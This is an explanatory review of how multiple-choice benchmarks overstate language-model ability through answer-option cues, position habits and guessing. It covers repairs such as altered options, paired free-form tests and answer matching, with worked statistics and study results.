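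Ovcharov recommends that anyone who needs a clean set filter the questions with several models from different developers and accept that fewer will remain. The experiment did not test this approach. Ovcharov also conjectures that stronger models will keep extracting more information from the options. If so, even a jointly filtered set may stay clean only until the next generation of models.

### Separating position habits from content

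Some models favour a position whatever the options contain. On the kept questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time. Its score of 29.2% without the stem is little evidence that it read the options, because always answering A would have scored 29.0%.

Ovcharov estimated the score a habit like this produces from how often the model chose each position and how often the correct answer was there, the same method as for guessing against an uneven key.

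| Model | Score without the stem | Expected from position habit | Difference, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (used for the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

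Llama 3.1 8B had a higher raw score than DeepSeek V4 Pro but gained almost nothing from the options' content. The other models in the study were all within 2 points of their expected score.

A second method needs no estimate of the habit. Ovcharov took 400 questions and showed each one four times, with the key in a different position each time. Let *q<sub>A</sub>*, *q<sub>B</sub>*, *q<sub>C</sub>* and *q<sub>D</sub>* be the probabilities that a model chooses each position. If the content of the options has no effect, the model is right with probability *q<sub>A</sub>* when the key is at A, *q<sub>B</sub>* when it is at B, and so on. Its average score over the four placements is

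(*q<sub>A</sub>* + *q<sub>B</sub>* + *q<sub>C</sub>* + *q<sub>D</sub>*) / 4 = 1/4

because a model always chooses one of the four positions. A model that answers A 92% of the time would score 92% with the key at A and very little elsewhere, for an average of 25%. Any average clearly above that must come from the content.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favored option D but also used the content. It was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer was A and 65.0% when it was D. It chose D only 45.0% of the time overall, so it was more likely to choose D when D was correct. Its average accuracy was 35.7%. GPT-5.6 had almost no preference for any position and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which was not clearly different from chance.

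Shuffling the options is a common precaution, but it deals only with a model's habit of favouring certain positions. A model that recognises the wording of a statute will find it wherever it appears.

### Replacing the distractors

Wrong options may stand out because they don't sound like law. Ovcharov replaced them with real law, using correct answers to other questions in the same legal specialisation, matched for type and length. On 197 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score without the stem fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, while its score with the stem fell only from 79.2% to 74.6%.

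A score of 16.8% is well below chance, which means the new distractors looked more correct than the key. If a test maker drew all four options at random from one pool of true statements and then wrote the question for one of them, the options alone could not reveal the key. Borrowed distractors are different because someone has to select them to suit an existing question. When Ovcharov chose statements similar to the question, the three distractors resembled one another and the key became the odd one out. No selection rule that Ovcharov tried brought the score to chance.

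A respondent could exploit the new questions by reversing the pattern, but a simple reversal would help less than Ovcharov implies by calling them as exploitable as the old ones. Someone who rejects Sonnet's choice and picks at random among the other three options is right (1 − 0.168)/3, or 27.7%, of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among all four. A respondent who learned exactly how the borrowed distractors differ might do better.

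Distractors written by a model could create a different cue. Without the stem, Sonnet scored 38.1% on 113 questions whose distractors it had written, compared with 27.4% on the human-written originals. The sample is too small to establish a difference, but test makers can avoid the risk by not writing distractors with a model from a family they intend to evaluate.

### Replacing the key: "No other option is correct"

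All these repairs remove only the cues that a particular program or model had found. The respondent still chooses among complete answers, one of which is correct. Other repairs change what the respondent has to do.

Raman and colleagues replaced one option in every question with "No other option is correct". In one question out of *k*, where *k* is the number of options, it replaced the correct answer and so became correct itself. In the others, it replaced a randomly chosen wrong option. Always choosing it would therefore give only a chance-level score.

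In the garden question, suppose this statement replaces option B, 5 metres. A student who calculates 5.3 metres and looks for the nearest option will now choose 4 metres and be wrong. Elimination is also riskier, because ruling out 8 and 10 metres no longer shows that the answer is 4. Working backwards still succeeds, because a student who finds that none of the three widths gives an area of 40 square metres can safely choose the new statement.

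When the models saw only the options, the change brought their scores much closer to chance. Reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 percentage points to 5.3, partly because they chose the new statement 55.8% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the question as a trick. Some of the drop in scores may therefore reflect a bad guess about the test rather than the loss of useful cues, and a model that learned how often the new statement was correct could recover some of it.

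Raman and colleagues also had reasoning models work on the question before seeing the options, which included the new statement. Accuracy was 2 to 15 percentage points lower than when the models saw the question and the ordinary options together. When the key was missing, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 detected its absence on only 58% of questions and chose a wrong answer on the other 42%. An ordinary test would not have revealed these errors because it always includes the key.

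Chizhov and colleagues found something similar when they replaced the correct option with "none of the above" on common-sense benchmarks. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, rarely chose it. They point out that its other choices may not always be mistakes, because some options marked wrong are acceptable answers.

### Options that mean nothing without the stem

Ovcharov found no leak in LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss law examinations. On its 1,655 four-option questions, GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the stem, compared with 80.8% and 64.2% with it.

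LEXam's stems contain numbered statements, and its options are combinations such as "i and iii", the longest of which is 33 characters. With the stem hidden, the options contain no law for a model to recognise, so a stronger model has no more information to use than a weak one. The format provides this protection regardless of which model someone used as a filter.

Results on WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark with two single-word options per question, fit the same explanation. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the question, Gemma 3 12B scored 49.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On PIQA, where the options are longer, it scored 77.1% without the question. WinoGrande is weaker evidence than LEXam because Gemma scored only 58.9% on it even with the question.

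Students who can see the stem can still eliminate options in this format. Suppose the options are "i and ii", "ii and iii", "i and iii" and "iii only". A student who knows that statement ii is false can discard the first two. If the student also knows that statement i is true, the third option must be the key, and the student never has to consider statement iii. The listed combinations help the student find the answer, as the widths do in the garden question.

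### Selecting every correct statement

A test maker can remove the list of combinations and ask the respondent to select all the true statements. If credit requires the exact set, *s* statements allow 2<sup>*s*</sup> − 1 possible answers, assuming at least one is true.

| Statements | Possible answers | Chance rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7% |
| 5 | 31 | 3.2% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.2% |

LEXam's longest option includes a statement numbered nine. Someone guessing which of nine statements are true would get all nine right 0.2% of the time. Offering four ready-made combinations raises that chance to 25%.

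The low chance rate depends on varying the number of true statements and giving credit only when all five are marked correctly. If exactly two of the five statements are true on every question, a respondent who notices has only ten pairs to choose from, and the chance rate triples to 10%. If the test gives credit for each statement separately, a respondent who marks at random gets half the credit on average, as on a yes/no test.

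Exact-set scoring also gives little credit for partial knowledge. A respondent who knows the right answer for three of five statements and guesses the other two gets credit a quarter of the time. One who has a 90% chance of judging each statement correctly gets the whole set right on only 59% of questions, if the errors are independent. A low score may therefore greatly understate what a respondent knows, whereas the usual problem with multiple choice is that guessing inflates scores.

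Asking respondents to select all the true statements makes it harder to guess the right answer by chance, but it doesn't remove cues in the wording. Suppose the statements had the same flaws as TruthfulQA's answers, and a respondent could use them to tell true from false 68.9% of the time. With five statements and independent errors, that respondent would get the exact set right on 0.689<sup>5</sup>, or about 16%, of questions. This is a much smaller problem than a score of 68.9% on a two-option test, but still about five times the chance rate.

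### Cues in tests of dangerous knowledge

Cues that raise a model's score on TruthfulQA make it look more honest than it is. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen, the same cues would make a model look more hazardous than it is.

The error is more serious when developers use such a test to check whether they have removed the knowledge from a model. Suppose cues let a model with no knowledge of the subject answer 35% of a four-option test correctly. A developer who expects such a model to score 25% would wrongly conclude that some knowledge was left.

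The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that knows 40% of the answers and uses the cues on the rest scores 61%. Training that disrupts its use of the cues but removes no knowledge would lower the score to 55%, and the developer might report the drop as progress. Measuring choices-only accuracy before and after training would help expose both mistakes.

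## Experiments that remove the answer options

Most of the repairs described so far still show the respondent the correct answer. Researchers can also use a paired design, in which a model answers the same questions with and without options, and compare the two scores. Differences in subject matter can't explain a gap between the scores, as they might with two separate tests.

Part of the gap is luck. By the know-or-guess formula, a model that can answer 60% of four-option questions without the options will score 70% when it sees them. Raman and colleagues measure exploitation as the amount by which the multiple-choice score exceeds this prediction. If *A*<sub>MC</sub> is the accuracy with *k* options and *A*<sub>FT</sub> is the accuracy in free text, the measure is

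*E* = (*A*<sub>MC</sub> − 1/*k*) − *A*<sub>FT</sub>(*k* − 1)/*k*

For a model that scores 90% with four options and 60% without options, *E* is (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75, or 20 percentage points. Blind guessing accounts for the other 10 points of the 30-point raw gap.

The largest possible *E* depends on the free-form score. It is 30 points for this model but only 3 for one that scores 96% without options. Such models are easier to compare by their *recovery rate*, the share of the questions they missed without options that they get right with them. If this model still gets the original 60 of every 100 questions right when it sees the options, it must also get 30 of the other 40 right. Its recovery rate is then 75%, three times what blind guessing would achieve.

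Neither figure shows how the model got the extra credit. *E* rises when the model eliminates options or works backwards from them, but also when having the options makes the question easier to answer, or the answer easier to mark, in any other way.

### Five ways to present a question

Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. For benchmarks that were originally multiple choice, they dropped questions that made no sense without their options, such as those asking "which of the following". This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 7,130. For benchmarks that were originally free-form, such as the competition problems in MATH, they mostly used distractors taken from the wrong answers of 60 openly available models.

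| Presentation | What the model sees first | What it sees after reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free-form | Question | Nothing more |
| Ordinary multiple choice | Question and options | Nothing more |
| Altered multiple choice | Question and options, one replaced by "No other option is correct" | Nothing more |
| Two-stage | Question | Options |
| Altered two-stage | Question | Options, one replaced as above |

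In the main comparison, Raman and colleagues found that models with more than roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher with options than without. Reasoning models tended to beat the blind-guessing prediction, and most gained more from the options than any other model did. Small models tended to score lower with the options, apparently because good distractors misled them.

To test whether models simply choose the option nearest to a wrong answer, the researchers looked at questions that a model got right with options and wrong without them. Choosing the nearest option explained about 23% of these cases for reasoning models. The share was much higher for some small models, reaching 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

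The other 77% may not have been exploitation. Reasoning models generate their answers with some randomness, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. These chance differences occur in both directions and roughly cancel out in *E*, but the 77% includes only those that favour multiple choice.

Raman and colleagues also found that a model's wrong choice often suggests a different mistake from the one it made. In the garden question, a model may calculate 7.4 and pick 8 metres because it is the nearest width, which makes it look as if the model dropped a minus sign.

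### Other reasons for the gap

Options also show what kind of answer the examiner wants. If the four widths are 4.8, 5.2, 5.6 and 6.1 metres, the answer should evidently be in metres to one decimal place. A model that sees only the question may reasonably answer "about 5 metres" and lose the mark. It seems unfair to count this help as exploitation, because a real user could have told the model how precise to be.

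Removing the answer options can lower scores by a large amount. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that combines several kinds of input and corrupts some of them. In the most corrupted condition, where the right response was to decline to answer, two versions of a Qwen model scored 57% to 72% with options and 8% to 22% without. The options included abstaining, so the model only had to select it. Without them, the model had to infer that declining was acceptable.

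A strict grader also widens the gap, because it can reject a correct free-form answer but grades letters correctly. Under Raman and colleagues' rounding rule, "5" should match 5.3, but the code printed in their appendix would mark it wrong. Python turns 5 into 5.0 before the code counts the digits after the decimal point, so the code would compare 5.0 with 5.3.

Suppose a grader rejects one in ten correct free-form answers. A model whose true free-form accuracy is 66.7% will then score 60%. If it scores 90% with options, its measured *E* will be 20 points instead of the true 15.

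### Reasoning before seeing the options

The two-stage presentations help separate these causes. The model first solves the problem without options, then sees them and chooses the one that matches its answer. Models without built-in reasoning had to choose a letter immediately, so they could not rework the problem. The table shows which advantages of multiple choice remain.

| Advantage | Options shown from the start | Options shown after reasoning |
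| --- | --- | --- |
| Working backwards while solving | Yes | No |
| Knowing what kind of answer is wanted | Yes | Only in time to restate the answer |
| Choosing the nearest option | Yes | Yes |
| Guessing after failing to solve | Yes | Yes |
| Avoiding a strict free-form grader | Yes | Yes |

If a model scores higher in the two-stage presentation than in free text, the cause could be anything listed in the last three rows, or a restated answer. If it scores higher still when the options come first, it probably used the options while reasoning. The experiment can't show whether the model worked backwards from them or they cleared up an ambiguous question.

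Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free-form performance as long as models reason only before they see the options. But choosing an option afterwards introduces its own errors. Qwen2.5-32B answered correctly in free text and then picked the wrong letter 67.5% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a DeepSeek R1 model of the same size.

To allow for such slips, the researchers gave a model credit if it was right in either the free-form or the two-stage presentation. The three largest models without built-in reasoning still scored lower than they did with the options visible from the start. Overly strict grading is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model whose free-form answer was wrongly rejected could still earn credit by choosing the matching letter. This result is the study's best evidence that large models use the options while they reason.

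The test works less well for reasoning models, which reason again once they see the options. Most of them did better with the two chances than with ordinary multiple choice. The Qwen3 models were an exception because the researchers could switch off their reasoning for the second stage. With it off, they did better on ordinary multiple choice, and by a wider margin than the three large models did.

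### Newer models

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 670 atmospheric science problems. In one version, the models chose among four options. In the other, they had to write a program to calculate the answer, and the grader accepted any result within 5% of the correct value.

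To check whether the grader was too strict, the researchers also accepted results within 20%. This raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score only from 60.0% to 61.9%, so near misses explain very little of the gap.

Faulty answer keys explain more of the gap between accuracy with and without options. The researchers found defects in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing them raised accuracy without options by 6 to 18 points, but accuracy with options by only 2 to 6. When the key is wrong, a model that calculates the true answer is always marked wrong, whereas one that sees the options may still choose the keyed answer.

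After this repair and correction for guessing, the gap was still 12 to 27 points across six models. Ran and colleagues correct the multiple-choice score and then subtract the free-form score, which gives *E* multiplied by *k*/(*k* − 1). Their range therefore corresponds to an *E* of 9 to 20 points.

Having to write a program probably makes the task only slightly harder for capable models. When such models answered a different set of problems in prose, they scored within about 3 points of their usual results. The written responses also showed the nearest-option habit directly. Models often reached the same wrong value in both versions and, when given options, chose the closest one, sometimes remarking that their value was not listed.

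In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 14 models questions from medical examinations and had Claude Sonnet 5 compare the free-form answers with the key. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them, and two models specialised in medicine had the largest drops. The researchers used every available question in most of their benchmarks, so some of the drop may come from questions unsuited to free text. For example, a question about the best next step in treatment may have several defensible answers until the options narrow them down.

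The researchers also looked for signs of memorisation by asking models to reconstruct each question from its options. The strongest models succeeded on about a quarter of the questions, but their multiple-choice accuracy remained high on the rest. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of their high scores.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on GPQA Diamond, with a panel of language models as graders. Some models had used up their word limit on reasoning and returned nothing. The researchers asked them again with a higher limit, because the blanks would have made the gap look larger. The table shows Raman and colleagues' measure for all three studies, before any faulty keys are removed. The medical row assumes that both averages cover the same four-option questions.

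| Test | Without options | With options | *E*, in points | Recovery rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.9% | 94.5% | 23 | 86% |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 53.0% | 80.1% | 15 | 58% |
| Atmospheric science, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45.8% | 88.1% | 29 | 78% |
| Medical examinations, average | 50.9% | 82.3% | 19 | 64% |
| GPQA Diamond, average of 11 models | 51% | 66% | 3 | 31% |
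| GPQA Diamond, best score in each format | 77% | 91% | 8 | 61% |

The average GPQA Diamond score fell by 15 points without options, but blind guessing accounts for 12 of them. Guessing leaves more of the drop in the best score unexplained, although different models may have scored highest in the two formats. Models therefore don't exploit the options in every four-option test as much as they did in the atmospheric problems. Numerical problems may be especially vulnerable, because a model can test each value or pick the one nearest its own result.

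### Effects on rankings

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports results for six models on 850 paired news items, with and without answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without, and the recovery rate was about 55%. The drop ranged from 11% to 22% across models, but the models ranked the same in both formats.

Rankings of models with close scores are less secure. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tests a partial alternative to removing the options, in which several questions share one pool of answers, so a model that eliminates two or three still has many left to choose from. The six models that had scored above 80% on ordinary multiple choice lost at most 14 points, while the five below 77% lost between 15 and 24. On QuALITY, a reading test, gpt-oss-120b had led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points but fell behind because it lost 20 points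 while Gemma lost 15.

In the shared-pool experiment, weaker models gained most from the options, whereas Raman and colleagues found the largest gaps among the biggest models. The two experiments remove different things. Pooling mainly removes the benefit of elimination, because a model can still test the pooled answers against the question. Stronger models may depend more on working backwards from the answers, though neither study tested this directly.

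### When multiple choice gives too low a score

Answer options can also lower a model's score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) covers 60 cases in which a model had to decide how urgently a patient needed care. With cases described in ordinary language, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 16.7 points higher in free text than with lettered options. It gained most on cases whose correct answer was C, where its accuracy rose from 10% to 80%. A 12-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 10 points lower in free text than with options.

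*ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven models on six clinical cases, with and without answer options. Of the 42 pairs of verdicts, ten changed from fail to pass when the options were removed and six changed from pass to fail. The paper takes this as proof of a format effect because the confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts excludes zero. But a model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, so some verdicts would change even if the format made no difference. Six of the ten improvements also came from a single case.

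A program that extracts answers from a model's responses may miss the model's choice, even when that choice is correct. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, using eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and a corrected selection of 5,700 MMLU questions. The program searched for patterns such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. When the models reasoned before answering, it found no answer in 8.2% of responses overall and 11.3% of those in science and mathematics.

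For the same responses, the models' average score was 57.6% with this program and 60.3% with a language model trained to extract answers. The language model also agreed better with human annotators, who had read 1,000 responses and recorded which option, if any, each one gave as its answer.

The higher figure may be a slight overestimate. In one response, a model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then ended with "B. Africa". The annotators treated such contradictory responses as having no valid answer. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses of this kind, and the better of two extraction models rejected only 1.9% of them. The extraction models also sometimes solved a question themselves when the response had not chosen an option, which could give a model credit for an answer it never gave.

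In a paired experiment, extraction errors can shrink or widen the measured gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores. A missed letter shrinks the gap by lowering the multiple-choice score, while a missed free-form answer widens it.

### Requiring an explanation

Another approach keeps the options but requires the model to justify its choice. In a 2025 workshop paper from Amazon, *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen tested 21 models on the 448 questions in GPQA's main set and on 500 questions about Amazon's cloud services. A response earned full credit only if it gave the right option and a Claude model accepted its explanation after comparing it with a reference.

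Scores fell by about 10 to 45 points. Some of this drop would happen even with a perfect grader, because a model that guesses blindly should fail to explain its lucky answers. With four options, the expected drop is a third of the share of wrong answers, as in the correction for guessing. The last column of this table, for GPQA, gives the expected drop.

| Model | Right option | Right option and accepted explanation | Drop, in points | Drop expected from blind guessing |
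| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 51.1% | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 48.9% | 30.4% | 18.5 | 17.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 38.4% | 16.3% | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9% | 22.5% | 26.3 | 17.0 |

When the answer options were removed, the three Claude models' accuracy dropped about as much as expected from losing blind guesses. Llama 3.3 70B lost 9 points more than expected on GPQA. On the cloud questions, its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 25.0%, although losing lucky guesses should have lowered it by at most 10 points.

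Some of Llama's larger drop may come from the grading. On conceptual questions, the grader could require an explanation of why the wrong options were wrong, but the prompt told models to write at most four or five sentences. The grader also came from the same family as the models with the smallest drops. Zhang and Nguyen don't report checking its decisions against human graders.

They did find clear false positives when they inspected the explanations. In some, a model miscalculated, got a value that was not listed, and chose the nearest option. In another, the question asked how many oxygen atoms the main product of a reaction contains. The model named methyl cyclopentanone instead of cyclohexanone, but both molecules have one oxygen atom, so it chose the right option. Removing the options would not have exposed this mistake, because a free-form answer of "1" would also match the key.

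## Free-form answer matching compared with human grading

When a test has no answer options, someone has to grade what the respondent writes. The strictness of that grading affected several of the gaps between formats in the previous section, so a free-form score is only as reliable as its grader. Chandak and colleagues proposed answer matching for grading free text in bulk, and in 2025 they checked it against human graders.

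### The procedure

The model being tested is given the question without its options and writes a response. A second language model, the *matcher*, receives the question, a reference answer and the response. It outputs 1 if the response matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the question comes from a multiple-choice test, the correct option is the reference answer.

For the garden question, the reference would be "5 metres", and the matcher should accept "five metres" or "500 cm". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which uses answer matching to mark forecasts, gives the example of the reference "Federal Bureau of Investigation". A model may well answer "the FBI" or "F.B.I.", and the matcher should accept either.

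Chandak and colleagues gave their matchers more detailed instructions. The response must contain at least as much information as the reference and may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". It may also include other correct answers. A number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher should judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

A judge without a reference has a harder task than a matcher because it must use its own knowledge to decide whether the response is right. To judge "five metres", it must solve the equation or at least multiply 5 by 8. A matcher only has to recognise that "five metres" and "5 metres" mean the same thing.

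If a question has only one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can judge a response by comparing the two, but someone who can only judge would have to try candidates one by one to find it. Chandak and colleagues measured both abilities in Qwen models of several sizes, on MMLU-Pro and MATH. The models were about as accurate at judging answers as at producing them, and much more accurate at answering multiple-choice questions. A judge without a reference answer is therefore likely to do poorly on the same questions as the model it is marking, unless it is much stronger.

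Some tasks are easier to check directly than by matching answers to a reference. If a question asks for any prime number above 100 and the reference is 101, a matcher should reject 103, but a short program could confirm that 103 is prime.

### The test on MATH

Chandak and colleagues compared several evaluation methods on MATH problems, which also exist in a multiple-choice version. They did not need human graders because a rule-based program can mark most free-form answers to these problems. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the hardest problems and used Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, to measure how well each method agreed with the program's marks.

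| Method | Scott's pi |
| --- | --- |
| Matching by DeepSeek v3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
| Matching by Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference by DeepSeek v3 | 0.72 |
| Option-by-option verification | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the model finds most probable as a continuation | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer made more difference than the size of the grader. A very small model with the reference answer did far better than DeepSeek v3 without it.

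In option-by-option verification, the model sees the question with one option at a time and says whether that option is correct. It earns credit only if it accepts the key and rejects every distractor. The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of questions about virology, uses this format. A respondent can no longer look for the odd one out, and blind guessing earns less. A guesser who accepts each of *k* options with probability 1/*k*, which is the best rate, gets credit with probability

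(1/*k*)(1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

This is 10.5% with four options and 3.9% with ten. But the respondent still sees the key and can work backwards by multiplying 5 by 8.

On MATH, option-by-option verification put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But a pi of 0.43 at that level of accuracy means that verification disagreed with the rule-based marks on about 28% of questions. The totals were close because verification's errors in each direction roughly cancelled out.

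The comparison is somewhat unfair to the multiple-choice methods. A matcher and the rule-based program grade the same text, but multiple choice requires a new attempt at the question, and a model's success can vary between attempts. If a model always solves 40% of the problems, never solves another 40% and solves the remaining 20% half the time, two free-form attempts would agree on 90% of problems. Even with perfect grading, pi would be only 0.8.

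Variation between attempts probably explains only a minority of the disagreement with ordinary multiple choice, because it should produce errors in both directions and 85% of the errors were false positives. Blind guessing doesn't explain the rest, because with four options, a perfectly consistent model that solved 52% of the problems and guessed on the others would still have a pi of about 0.75.

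### The test against human graders

Many answers on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond are in ordinary language, so two of the researchers marked responses by hand. For MMLU-Pro, they split 800 questions evenly among GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B, so each model answered 200. For GPQA Diamond, each model answered all 198 questions.

The two graders worked independently, using web search and calculators, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each response matched the reference answer. They also rated whether the question was specific enough to answer without options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison included only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders judged to meet both criteria.

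Recent matchers agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two human graders agreed with each other. Even Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice and option-by-option verification did worse still. When DeepSeek v3 and o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, judged without a reference answer, more than 80% of their errors were false positives.

This is strong evidence that a matcher can replace a person who has the same reference, but weaker evidence that the marks are correct. The subject matter was so specialised that the human graders could only compare each response with the reference. If the reference is wrong and a model gives the true answer, the human and the matcher will both reject it, and a judge that accepts it without seeing the reference will be wrongly charged with a false positive. The graders were also testing their own proposal,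 though they published their annotations for others to check.

The results date from mid-2025 and depend on fairly recent models to do the matching. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from July 2023, already seemed to agree with human graders at least as well as multiple choice did. Chandak and colleagues still think an earlier switch to answer matching would have been a mistake, because models of that generation matched answers poorly, while multiple-choice tests at least measured multiple-choice performance reliably.

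### Strict and lenient errors

A later comparison found its matcher too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about legislation, had a language model mark GPT-4o's answers against official ones, and two of its authors marked them as well.

| | Human: correct | Human: incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matcher: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Matcher: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The matcher accepted 3% of the incorrect answers but rejected 15% of the correct ones, often because they were less specific than the reference. It agreed with the humans on 88.3% of answers, which corresponds to a pi of 0.74. That is well below the best results on MATH, though legal answers are harder to compare than formulas.

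The effect on a score follows from the two error rates. If a model's true accuracy is *t*, and the matcher rejects a share *x* of correct answers and accepts a share *y* of wrong ones, then

measured accuracy = *t*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *t*)*y*

In the legal example, a model with a true accuracy of 72% scores 62%. False rejections matter most for strong models, which give many correct answers, and false acceptances matter most for weak ones.

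If the matcher has the same error rates for every model, and *x* + *y* is less than 1, the ranking stays the same. The gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − *x* − *y*, so a 10-point lead would become about 8 points on the legal questions. The ranking can change if error rates differ between models, for example because one model writes terse answers that the matcher treats as underspecified.

### Scores and rankings without the options

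Chandak and colleagues tested 17 models with and without answer options. On the 126 GPQA Diamond questions, scores were more than 20 points lower without the options, and the best model scored 60%. They conclude that tests that look nearly solved in multiple-choice form still have room to measure progress. However, blind guessing would account for 10 points of the best model's drop.

The ranking also changed, and some of the changes were statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, perhaps because their developers optimised them for conversation. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond.

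Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also fell considerably on the unfiltered version of MMLU-Pro, but not on the filtered questions. The researchers argue that questions unsuited to free text only add noise to a ranking, but these two drops suggest that the noise may not affect all models equally. A model could gain places without knowing more if it happened to phrase vague answers as an examiner would.

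In June 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reported a best free-form score of 77% on GPQA Diamond, marked by a panel of five language models with kappa values between 0.73 and 0.92. The graders were different and the questions may have been too, so the rise from 60% to 77% is not a measure of progress over the year.

The same study found that all the models in its pool failed on the same 12.7% of the free-form questions, and attributes this to the format. Lucky guesses alone could hide such shared failures in multiple choice. If 11 models guess independently on a four-option question that none can answer, the chance that all are wrong is 0.75<sup>11</sup>, or about 4%, so a shared failure rate of 12.7% would appear as about 0.5%.

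### What matching costs

Chandak and colleagues added up the cost of testing the 17 models and found that answer matching with DeepSeek v3 cost no more than multiple choice, even though it runs a second model on every answer. Answer matching with Llama 4 Scout could cost less, and of the matchers, Scout agreed most closely with the human graders.

Most of the expense is in generating the responses, since a matcher adds only a little text to read and a short verdict. All 17 models wrote more when they were given options. They typically solved the problem first, and if their result was not on the list, they tried again or went through the options one at a time.

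These figures don't include the human work of selecting the questions. The two graders spent about one minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five on each GPQA Diamond question, or roughly 60 hours between them, including the time spent marking responses. The selection only has to be done once, and other researchers have already reused it. *In-Place Feedback* (2025), for example, tests models on the same 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions.

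A developer can call the matcher less often by first trying methods that need less compute. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) checks for an exact match with a list of accepted answers and uses a language model only when there is none. This can recover a correct answer in unusual wording, but it can't correct an exact match that was accepted by mistake. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) offers an alternative, a small model trained specifically to compare answers with references.

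### Converting multiple-choice questions

As the paired experiments found, many questions make no sense or become too vague without their options.

One MMLU-Pro question asks for the "total change in entropy" when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The key is 0, because "total" includes the surroundings, which lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone, about 2.9 J/K, which would be right if the question had meant that. (When it saw the options, it got nearly the same value and picked the closest one, 3.2 J/K.)

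Chandak and colleagues first had DeepSeek v3 rate how well each MMLU-Pro question could stand alone, which reduced about 12,000 questions to 5,500. Human graders then accepted 493 of the 800 they saw, or 62%. If that share held for all 5,500, about 3,400 would remain, or 28% of the original set. On GPQA Diamond, the graders accepted 64% of the questions.

Filtering also changed the mix of subjects. It kept a larger share of science and engineering questions, because these often have a unique numerical answer, and sharply reduced the number of law, psychology and history questions. A free-form score on the filtered set therefore does not measure performance on MMLU-Pro as a whole.

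Studies also filter questions differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Raman and colleagues kept 7,130 MMLU-Pro questions for their free-form tests. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (*Gaming the Answer Matcher*, 2026) removed questions containing phrases such as "all of the above" and kept 3,367. The same filter kept all 198 GPQA Diamond questions, including the 72 that Chandak and colleagues' graders had rejected.

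Rewriting can save some questions that a filter would discard. *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) used a language model to convert 1,050 questions about industrial knowledge to free-form. The instructions required each new question to test the same point at the same level, have a definite answer and give no hint of the answer's range. If the original had several correct options, the new question includes the number of points the answer should contain.

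The prompt in *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, also forbids terms that did not appear in the original question. This stops the rewriter from giving away the answer, but also from adding detail to a question that is too vague without its options. In the entropy question, adding "of the gas and its surroundings" would remove the ambiguity.

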